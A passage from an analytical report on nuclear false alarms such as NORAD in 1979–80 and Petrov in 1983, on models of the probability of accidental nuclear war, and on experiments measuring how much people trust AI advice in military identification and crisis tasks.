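The sources differ in places. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC telephoned NORAD as soon as the missiles appeared, but no other account mentions the call. Brown's memo leaves out the order to stop engines.

Brown assured Carter that the duty officers had known from the start that the alarm was probably false, because the same display boards showed that no sensor had detected a launch. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. They report that everyone recognised the error within minutes.

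If so, it is hard to explain why the alarm lasted 33 minutes and moved up a level after NORAD had judged it false. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous". The higher-level conference led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which stayed in the air for several hours.

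NORAD installed software to catch the error if it recurred. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, displays again showed false missile counts of 2,000 at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 in Maryland. The new software did not stop them. SAC again sent its crews to start engines, although its officers had seen the same fault three days earlier.

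NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Pentagon ended its conference within two minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the officers kept this alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference. But SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. That explanation is probably right but may be incomplete, because, as Podvig points out, random 2s do not explain the false counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or 6 missiles on 6 June. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

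NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer contained missile numbers, and it added a display of everything it sent to the other posts. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting crews. Brzezinski (1980) also reported a permanent secure telephone link between the centres in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, so that officers could override a false computer warning sooner.

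### Soviet alarms and Stanislav Petrov

Test data also caused false alarms in the Soviet Union. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official visited an early-warning radar in the Far East. To show him how it worked, the unit's commander ran the operational computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a computer processed a calibration file containing an American missile's trajectory as though the missile were real. Podvig notes that neither alarm activated the launch procedure.

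The most famous case came on 26 September 1983. The Soviet satellite warning system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Shortly after midnight, its software signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more within minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre, and his crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

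Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, and he did not believe the United States would start a war with so few missiles. He also knew the new system was unreliable. A study of the case by Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer and was on duty only because a colleague was ill. The computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think such a high rating was possible under those conditions. Even so, he later put the odds of a real attack at about 50–50.

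In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association says he defied protocol and refused to pass on the alert. Chatham House thinks the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation. US-Soviet relations were very bad that autumn. Less than four weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner they mistook for an American spy plane, killing 269 people.

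Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The computer had apparently sent the alarm up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, so Petrov could not have withheld it. He added his judgement that it was false. Podvig thinks Petrov's superiors would probably have reached the same conclusion without him, since such alarms reached them fairly regularly and they knew the system was unreliable. There is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the warning. Even if it had, it would at most have sent the preliminary command, which was not a launch order.

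Podvig's argument from procedure is more persuasive than his argument from silence, because a record with almost no documents would show little of what the General Staff considered. Petrov's report made a correct decision easier for his superiors, but it was probably not the only safeguard against the alarm leading to nuclear war.

An earlier incident shows that Soviet officers could disregard an order generated by a machine. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the error and did not carry out the order.

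### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

In January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, where a Russian early-warning radar detected it. On radar it looked like a missile launched from an American submarine, and by all indications the system raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice.

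The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to speak to military leaders during the incident. Many later accounts treat this as the only time a head of state has activated such a device because of a suspected attack. Podvig doubts it happened. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the following day. Chatham House also considers it unclear when he became involved.

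The answer affects how analysts classify the alarm. If Yeltsin took part while the rocket was in flight, the case resembles an American missile attack conference, which is roughly how Barrett and colleagues treat it in their risk model. If he learned of it afterwards, the alarm stopped at a lower level. No account suggests that he sent the preliminary command.

### How close were the close calls?

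According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the American and Russian missile forces each came close to launching twice. Hart and Goldwater reached the opposite conclusion about June 1980, writing that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines. Brown likewise told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake.

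The counts give this view some support. In 1979, 1,622 missile display conferences led to 78 conferences about possible threats, two threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. Each level stopped most of what reached it. But these filters work best on errors that start at a sensor. The false data of June 1980 entered the system after NORAD had finished its analysis, so neither the sensor checks nor NORAD's screens could stop them from reaching the other command posts.

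In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises, the political scientist Scott Sagan treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen sometimes in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He also argues that military organisations are reluctant to learn from false alarms. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape, when the deeper problem was a design that allowed a small fault to look like a nuclear attack.

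Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Pentagon approved a separate test facility in under two months, a process that normally took 12 to 18 months. Brown called the situation "very serious" in his secret memo but recommended fixing it "with a minimum of publicity".

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

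The organisations learned some things, but mainly from their own mistakes. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and Norway changed its notification procedures after 1995. Between January 1978 and November 1979, simulated or recorded missile data caused two alarms in the Soviet Union and one in the United States. Either side might have benefited from the other's experience, but neither was likely to announce that it had mistaken a test for an attack.

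Sagan also argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, when commanders might have launched their bombers or done something worse. False warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, and they remained almost unknown for years.

American rules increased this danger. According to Bruce Blair, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning reports on what the Soviet Union was preparing to do. If any two agreed, NORAD had high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from a single type of sensor could produce that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of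 attack, since saboteurs might have disabled it.

By this standard, the most famous alarms may not be the most worrying. In June 1980 no sensor reported a launch, so even the crisis rule would not have produced high confidence. The October 1979 alarm came from a radar that reported a launch, and although it passed quickly in peacetime, it could have met NORAD's test if intelligence had also indicated a threat.

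### What a record without a catastrophe can show

The record shows that officers can recognise a false alarm, sometimes quickly and sometimes despite a computer's warning. It also shows that precautions such as starting bomber engines do not automatically lead to a launch. It can't show how likely the next serious alarm is to end badly, because that depends on which past alarms count as comparable.

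If all alarms in a group are alike and independent, and none led to a launch, their number sets an upper limit on the probability of a launch per alarm. At 95 percent confidence, that limit is 2 percent for the 147 display conferences about possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, about 0.014 percent for the 20,784 false indications, and 45 percent for the five documented threat assessment conferences. Nobody thinks the true probability was as high as 45 percent, but five cases are too few to rule it out by counting alone.

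The numbers for the larger groups are more reassuring because duty officers easily dismissed most of the events in them. They are weak evidence of what a president would do after a missile attack conference, since no American president has ever joined one because of a warning. The 1995 case might be one Russian example, if Yeltsin's account is true.

The record is also incomplete. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, but few details are public. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, though he cannot tell whether the Soviet military learned from them. None of the publicly known false alarms involved machine learning.

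### Lessons for AI

Podvig draws his main lesson for AI from June 1980, when officers gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though the sensors had detected nothing. He asks what would have happened if a sophisticated AI system had produced an assessment of the whole situation instead.

If Brown is right, the officers doubted the screen from the start, and SAC's crews started their engines because the rules required it. A person in the loop can disbelieve a computer and still set off a chain of actions, because the procedure requires them to act on what the display shows. Podvig notes that the checklists had no option for an officer who did not trust the system and could not explain its behaviour. Checklists for an AI warning display would need that option, and the officer would need the authority to use it.

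The second lesson is that the centre checking a warning may not be able to see what caused it. When SAC asked NORAD about the missiles on SAC's screen, NORAD could report what the sensors had detected, but it could not see the message that had made the missiles appear. An AI system could make this problem worse if NORAD's staff did not know how it had turned sensor data into an assessment. They could confirm that the sensors had detected no missiles but might not be able to explain why the system's assessment was different. Some officers might then suspect that the system had detected something they had missed.

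Errors are also harder to catch when they look plausible. The June alarms were absurd, with different numbers at different posts and missiles that had supposedly landed without exploding. The November alarm was much more convincing because programmers had designed the simulation to resemble a real attack. A machine-learning system that combines all the data into one consistent picture could make similarly convincing mistakes, and if every command post received the same picture, officers could no longer spot a fault by comparing screens.

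Developers of warning software rely heavily on simulated attacks, and each one run on a computer connected to the live system could cause another false alarm like those that test data caused in 1978 and 1979. Separate equipment for training and testing would remove most of that risk. The United States built NORAD a facility for this after the November 1979 alarm.

Chatham House recommends keeping people in charge of automated warning and encouraging duty officers to think creatively about the systems they use. Programmers could write Petrov's rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles into software, but they could not anticipate every situation in which an officer might need to doubt the software. Podvig is less confident in human oversight and thinks the design of the command system and the assumptions behind it may matter more than the technology's age. SAC's procedures assumed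 that an attack could come at any minute, and on 6 June its crews started their engines in response to a fault their commanders already knew about.

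## Models of the probability of accidental nuclear war

Since the early 1980s, a few analysts have tried to turn counts of false alarms into estimates of the risk of war. Most of their models multiply the same kinds of numbers:

accidental wars per year = false alarms per year × chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out × chance that leaders then launch

NORAD's conference counts supply the first number. Evidence for the second is thin, and for the third there is almost none.

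These models estimate an annual rate of war, λ. If wars arrived independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one in t years would be 1 − e^(−λt). A rate of 0.01 gives a 1 percent chance in a year, about 10 percent in a decade and 63 percent in a century. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, avoids the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it makes no sense without a period of time.

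### One false alarm or two

Marsh compared two launch policies. Under one, launch on warning, a single false alarm might be enough to start a war. She counted six threat assessment conferences in six years, so a president who launched after every one would start a war in about a year on average. She treated this as the shortest plausible wait, because an alarm would lead to a launch only if it lasted long enough to convince the president.

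Even so, the data fit the calculation badly. Marsh's definition of launch on warning requires the sensor site to confirm the threat, yet she wrote that the site detected no launch in any of the six cases. If that were true, none of them would have met her condition. Her account was wrong about at least the March 1980 case, when Soviet missiles were in flight.

Marsh defined launch under attack as requiring two kinds of sensor to report the same attack. She assumed that false alarms arrive independently, once a year on average, and that crews need at least three minutes to carry out a launch order. For a missile with a thirty-minute flight, the second false alarm would then have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of a second alarm in that window is about one in 19,500, and the average wait for an accidental war would be at least 19,467 years.

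That figure depends heavily on which alarms are counted, because the expected number of overlaps grows with the square of the alarm rate. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD averaged 143 display conferences a year about possible threats, and at that rate Marsh's formula gives roughly one overlap a year. This is far too high, since officers resolve most such alarms within minutes, but it shows how much the lower estimate depends on counting only the rarer kind of conference.

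The result depends just as heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of sensor fail independently. Suppose one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both. At one alarm a year, the wait for a war by false alarm falls from 19,467 years to about 100. The two-sensor rule still makes such a war much less likely, but by a factor of about 100 rather than 20,000.

### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

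Even a single alarm is dangerous if nobody can explain it before leaders must act. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They thought both sides expected a serious crisis to force them to adopt this policy, because otherwise they would have almost no time to decide.

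The 50 percent estimate applies only once a crisis has begun, and Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises begin. Marsh had already criticised Crissey and Sennott's earlier version of the model, which counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and treated retaliation as automatic once an alarm had lasted too long. A president can decline to launch, so the 50 percent estimate is better read as the chance of a very dangerous moment than of a war.

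A simplified example shows how the mechanism works. Suppose alarms arrive at 100 a year, which is within NORAD's range, and officers take 3.5 minutes on average to identify one as false. If these times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time is

e^(−decision time / average time to resolve)

The figures in this paragraph are illustrative. The chance that an alarm lasts longer than the ten minutes available to decide is 5.7 percent. A 30-day crisis would produce about eight alarms, with a 38 percent chance that at least one lasts that long.

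| Change | Average time to resolve | Decision time | Chance of at least one unresolved alarm in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 38% |
| Half as many alarms | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 21% |
| Checking takes half as long | 1.75 minutes | 10 minutes | 3% |
| Leaders have half as long | 3.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 86% |
| Both times halve | 1.75 minutes | 5 minutes | 38% |

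Faster checking reduces the danger much more than a similar cut in the number of alarms, because it acts on the exponent. But the exponent contains only the ratio of the two times, so faster checking by AI helps only if it shortens leaders' decision time by a smaller proportion. If AI halves the time needed to check an alarm and leaders lose half their decision time, nothing improves. If they lose only two of their ten minutes, the chance is 8 percent, still a large improvement.

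The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, but it implies that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is no harder to resolve than a new one. The alarm of 3 June 1980, which lasted 33 minutes, is a poor fit. With an average of 3.5 minutes, only about one alarm in 12,000 would last that long, and NORAD held just 999 conferences about possible threats in seven years. An average of six minutes would make the alarm's length unsurprising. It would also be unsurprising if the alarm were counted as resolved after three minutes, when NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch.

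Suppose instead that 98 percent of alarms are easy, taking three minutes on average to resolve, and 2 percent are hard, taking 28. The overall average is still 3.5 minutes, and the crisis risk starts at 33 percent. If AI halves the time for the easy alarms but can't help with the hard ones, the risk falls only to 12 percent. If leaders also have half as much time, it rises to 35 percent. These assumptions may be more realistic, because software learns best from familiar events such as test launches, while the alarms that lasted longest came from unfamiliar faults.

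### From a crisis to an annual risk

To estimate an annual probability, a model must also include how often crises occur and what leaders decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) does this for the United States and Russia with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The calculation multiplies probabilities where several events must all happen and adds rates where any one of several events would be enough.

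In calm times, their tree has one main path, in which officers promote a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference and leaders launch. A crisis opens a second path, in which a lower-level alarm can also reach leaders if it isn't resolved within the decision time. A nuclear terrorist attack that one country blames on the other can also start the sequence, but it contributes little to the total probability.

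Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain input a range. A computer then drew values from those ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk for each draw. The main inputs were these:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis starting in a year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Lower-level alarms per country | 43–255 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
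| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1–6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Decision time in a crisis, land-based missile | Russia 9–23 minutes; US 15–25.5 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Decision time in a crisis, submarine missile | Russia 0–1 minute; US 0–5.5 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance of launch after a top-level alarm in calm times | 0–100%, average 33% | One case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket |
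| Chance of launch after a top-level alarm in a crisis | 0–100%, average 50% | No cases |

They ran the model twice, because analysts disagree about whether any leader would believe an alarm in calm times.

| Assumption | Mean annual probability | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

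The means are higher than the medians because a few draws with very high risk pull them up. In the first run, crises account for about half of the mean risk, although with these inputs the two countries would be in crisis only about 0.16 percent of the time. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

### Other routes to nuclear war

False alarms are only one way a nuclear war could start. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios in two groups. In six, a state that knows it is not under nuclear attack strikes first. These combine three starting points (a direct conventional war, a proxy war, or a crisis without fighting) with two kinds of escalation, intentional and inadvertent. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that another has already attacked it. Four of these involve an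 accidental, unauthorised or terrorist explosion, and four involve a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, human error or a technical fault.

A model limited to false alarms would include the benefit of better AI warning software but not the added temptation to strike first that AI missile-tracking software can create.

Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents, but they declined to calculate a probability because it would require "considerable guesswork". Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war, and the number of incidents found for each scenario partly reflects how openly each country keeps its records. The absence of a large nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because such a war might have left nobody to study the question.

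Other analysts have guessed at the probability. Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model by Hellman that covers only a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. It multiplies 0.06 triggering events a year by a one-in-three chance that each becomes a crisis, a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that nuclear use escalates to full-scale war. The resulting probability of full-scale nuclear war is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, considered crises, accidents and conventional wars together and put the probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent, or just over 1 percent a year if spread evenly.

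Several of these estimates are close to 1 percent, but their agreement does not strongly confirm them, because they cover different kinds of war and rely on much of the same Cold War history. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman, so the two models are not independent.

### How far the assumptions drive the results

The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues had no cases of launch in a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This assumption implies that leaders who receive a top-level alarm in a crisis launch half the time on average. If the true figure were 1 percent, the mean risk from crises would be fifty times lower.

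For calm times, they started from the same assumption and updated it with the number of past alarms that did not end in a launch. After n such alarms, the average estimate is 1 / (n + 2). They counted the 1995 Norwegian rocket as one case, which gives an estimate of one third. If Podvig is right that President Yeltsin probably took no part while the rocket was in flight, there are no cases and the estimate rises to a half, because the incident was the model's only evidence of restraint.

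The model also assumes that Russian procedures work like American ones. Under the best guesses for a crisis, an alarm about a submarine missile would almost always last longer than leaders have to decide in Russia, but only about 40 percent of the time in the United States. If half of all alarms concerned submarine missiles, Russia would account for roughly 70 percent of the alarms that outlast the decision time. But under the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. If Russia still does this, much of its share disappears. This correction would be large, though still small compared with the uncertainty about launch decisions.

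The alarm counts are also old. Barrett and colleagues used American figures from 1977 to 1983 because NORAD has apparently not released newer ones. Sensors and computers have changed since then, and nobody outside government knows whether alarms have become rarer.

Alarms are also not independent. A single faulty chip caused the alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, which a Poisson model would treat as three unrelated events. Crises may also produce more alarms. If alarms arrived twice as often in the worked example, the chance of an unresolved one would rise from 38 to 61 percent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes a way to account for such links by estimating each event's probability given the events before it. This makes the model more realistic, but someone still has to supply those probabilities.

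The historical record is only a weak test of the results. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war rule out an annual probability above 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the annual probability were 2 percent, there would still be an almost 50 percent chance of no accidental war in 37 years, and it would take about 150 years without one to reject that estimate.

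The paper acknowledges most of these problems. It says some of its inputs, including the chance of a crisis, are probably too high, but it also leaves out many ways the system could fail. It advises readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any single value.

### Comparisons that survive

A comparison between two policies can be more reliable than the risk estimate for either one, because unknown numbers that affect both equally cancel out. Barrett and colleagues studied a proposal to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give their missiles roughly the flight time of land-based ones. If both countries did this credibly, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, or from 0.3 to 0.03 percent if leaders would launch only in a crisis. The risk falls regardless of how often leaders would launch, provided the move doesn't change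 that number.

The size of the reduction is less certain because it depends on how many false alarms look like submarine missiles. The paper also warns that a country could exploit the new expectation by moving its submarines close again for a surprise attack. Still, its worked example suggests why distance matters so much. The paper's best guess is that a submarine missile aimed at the United States would leave 3.25 minutes to decide. With that much time, the chance of an unresolved alarm in a 30-day crisis is 96 percent, and halving the checking time reduces it only to 72 percent. With 20 minutes to decide, the chance is about 3 percent, even if checking is no faster.

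In a second comparison, both countries take their forces off alert half the time, and the modelled risk falls by about half. This reduction follows directly from the model's assumption that an alarm could not lead to a launch while forces are off alert. The model does not cover whether a country could lower its alert in secret or what its rival would do after finding out.

Marsh's ranking of the two launch policies also holds, even though her figure of 19,467 years does not, because requiring a second kind of sensor to agree removes some false alarms whatever the exact rate. Barrett notes that it does not remove false alarms that start outside the sensors.

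### Adding AI to the models

AI can change every term in the calculation. It may reduce false alarms and misses, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) suggests, and it may speed up checking. Baum and colleagues expected technical faults to pose less risk over time, assuming that governments buy equipment wisely. But new software brings new kinds of fault, which the old counts don't cover.

When comparing the risk with and without AI, the chance that leaders launch on an unresolved alarm may not cancel out, since leaders who trust a better system may act on its alarms more readily. In the worked example, halving the checking time makes unresolved alarms about 17 times rarer, so leaders would have to become about 17 times more likely to launch on each remaining one to erase the benefit. No model yet includes a measured value for how trust in AI changes the chance of a launch.

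In the model by Barrett and colleagues, lowering the rate of false alarms also reduced the risk less than proportionally, but for a different reason. Fewer past alarms meant fewer examples of officers dismissing one, so the formula gave a higher probability that the next would reach national leaders. This effect comes from their statistical method, not from evidence about how officers behave.

There appears to be no published numerical estimate of how AI in nuclear warning changes the annual risk of accidental war. The closest recent work, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), breaks the path to a war between great powers into stages and considers how AI might affect proxy conflicts. It rates AI "somewhat likely" to raise the probability of such a war, because autonomous weapons could hit the wrong targets and disinformation could interfere with crisis talks. It also says AI could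 improve early warning enough to offset or even reverse some of the added risk.

A numerical estimate would require at least the full distribution of the time crews using the software take to resolve an alarm, including the slowest cases, and the decision time commanders preserve in practice. Armed forces could measure both in exercises. Without these measurements, a government that proposed a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch could not reliably show that its system met that limit.

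## Experiments on machine advice and automated threats

Models of accidental war have no measured value for how much people would trust an AI warning. Researchers can't test a president with a real nuclear alarm, but they have measured how people respond to machine advice in simpler military tasks. They have also tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes the other side more likely to back down. An automated threat resembles Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance.

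### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as belonging to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer.

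The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether it was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits.

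That is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The results are therefore better evidence of who followed the machine's advice than of who relied on it too much. The estimate for the best-informed people is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

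Harder rounds, with less time and more of the aircraft hidden, raised the rate of switching by three to four percentage points, whether the advice came from a person or a machine. An unclear missile warning might have a similar effect on a hurried crew. Participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when testing was unfinished, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards, and may prefer an algorithm to a human analyst even when the algorithm's testing and the analyst's training are both incomplete.

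### Cadets at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

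| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. On either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public.

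Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Neither factor had much effect on the public. The cadets' ratio is more reliable than the underlying rates, because the paper's text and tables give different figures for how often each group switched.

Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI was the cause, because after controlling for cadet status, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow bad advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of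 the public. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, who earned a little course credit.

The last row of the table probably counts people who already agreed with the machine as having rejected its advice. In that row, cadets appear to reject good advice as often as anyone else, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as equal algorithm aversion. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of them, there should be about 519 rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. If half of that advice was correct, cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 correct recommendations. But they were good at the task, so in many of those rounds they had probably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change. A better measure would count only the rounds in which someone started with the wrong answer and the machine offered the right one.

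The same problem affects the figures for bad advice, but in that case it probably makes the cadets look worse than they were. They were right more often to begin with, so wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

### How far cadets stand for commanders

Kahn and colleagues chose cadets partly because the Army draws many of its senior leaders from West Point. But the cadets were about 23 and had not begun their careers as officers. They will also join the Army, whereas the Space Force runs American missile warning. Their task was closer to a junior operator's job of classifying a track than to a general's job of judging an alarm or a president's job of deciding how to respond.

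The study is reasonable evidence that young people with military training can resist bad advice when they can check it themselves, but weak evidence about senior commanders, who may see only a summary and have no picture to compare it with. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with mid-career and senior officers, and with other military branches.

The experiment may also underestimate how much people would rely on a good warning system. The advice was wrong about half the time, and participants had only ten rounds to build trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People might therefore be especially likely to believe the rare errors of a nuclear warning system with a long record of accuracy.

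The test also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software has raised no alert. In nuclear warning, such an error would mean missing an attack.

### A crisis exercise

Experienced officials may start out more sceptical than the public. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, organised with State Department funding. The wider project brought together US officials, nuclear specialists and AI researchers. In the exercise, players advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Successive rounds introduced AI tools for combining data, supporting decisions and choosing targets, along with attacks on those tools.

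The players trusted human sources of advice more than machines. They wanted to know how accurate the software was, who had tested it and whether an enemy could have corrupted its data. Some said that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

Distrust did not always lead players to reject the software. They generally accepted a tool for reducing casualties but disagreed about one that analysed the risk of escalation. Some were not comfortable using the results but wanted to leave the systems running during the crisis to learn how accurate they were. That could be risky in a real headquarters, because officers who had meant only to observe the software might start to rely on it as pressure rose.

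This evidence is less precise than that from the aircraft experiments. The organisers did not measure the gap in confidence between human and machine sources, and they had no comparison group. The mix of players probably affected the result too. Wehsener and colleagues write that the AI researchers asked the important technical questions, and that a group of decision-makers without that background would probably have produced very different results.

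### Two ways to misuse a warning

The players worried that leaders might distrust a system's correct advice and trust its mistakes. The same crew, or even the same person, can make both errors, because trust depends on how difficult the task is, what people know about the software and whether its advice fits what they already believe.

Suppose a crew judges 1,000 harmless events and, on its own, would mistake 100 of them for attacks. The software would mistake 50, and its errors are independent of the crew's. Both would then be wrong about five events. The software could correct the crew's other 95 mistakes, but it could also mislead the crew about 45 events that the crew had judged correctly.

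| What the crew does when it disagrees with the software | False alarms it passes on |
|---|---|
| Always ignores the software | 100 |
| Follows the software half the time, whether it is right or wrong | 75 |
| Always follows the software | 50 |
| Accepts 80% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones | 33 |

A crew that always ignores the software misses 95 good corrections, while one that always follows it passes on 45 false alarms it would otherwise have caught. Crews do best when they can tell good advice from bad, which requires evidence the software has not already processed. Simply telling them to be more sceptical could lead them to accept fewer bad recommendations but increase the number of false alarms overall.

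In a real attack, an over-reliant crew might accept a mistaken all-clear, while an under-reliant one might dismiss a correct warning.

The experiments tested people one at a time, whereas several officers judge a nuclear warning in turn. If three officers each had the cadets' 8.3 percent chance of accepting a wrong report and judged independently, all three would accept about one wrong report in 1,750. If the second and third trusted the first, all three would accept 8.3 percent of wrong reports.

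Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could adopt procedures that require its personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The result would look like automation bias even if no individual was biased. Similarly, American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 because the rules required it, rather than because they believed the warning.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

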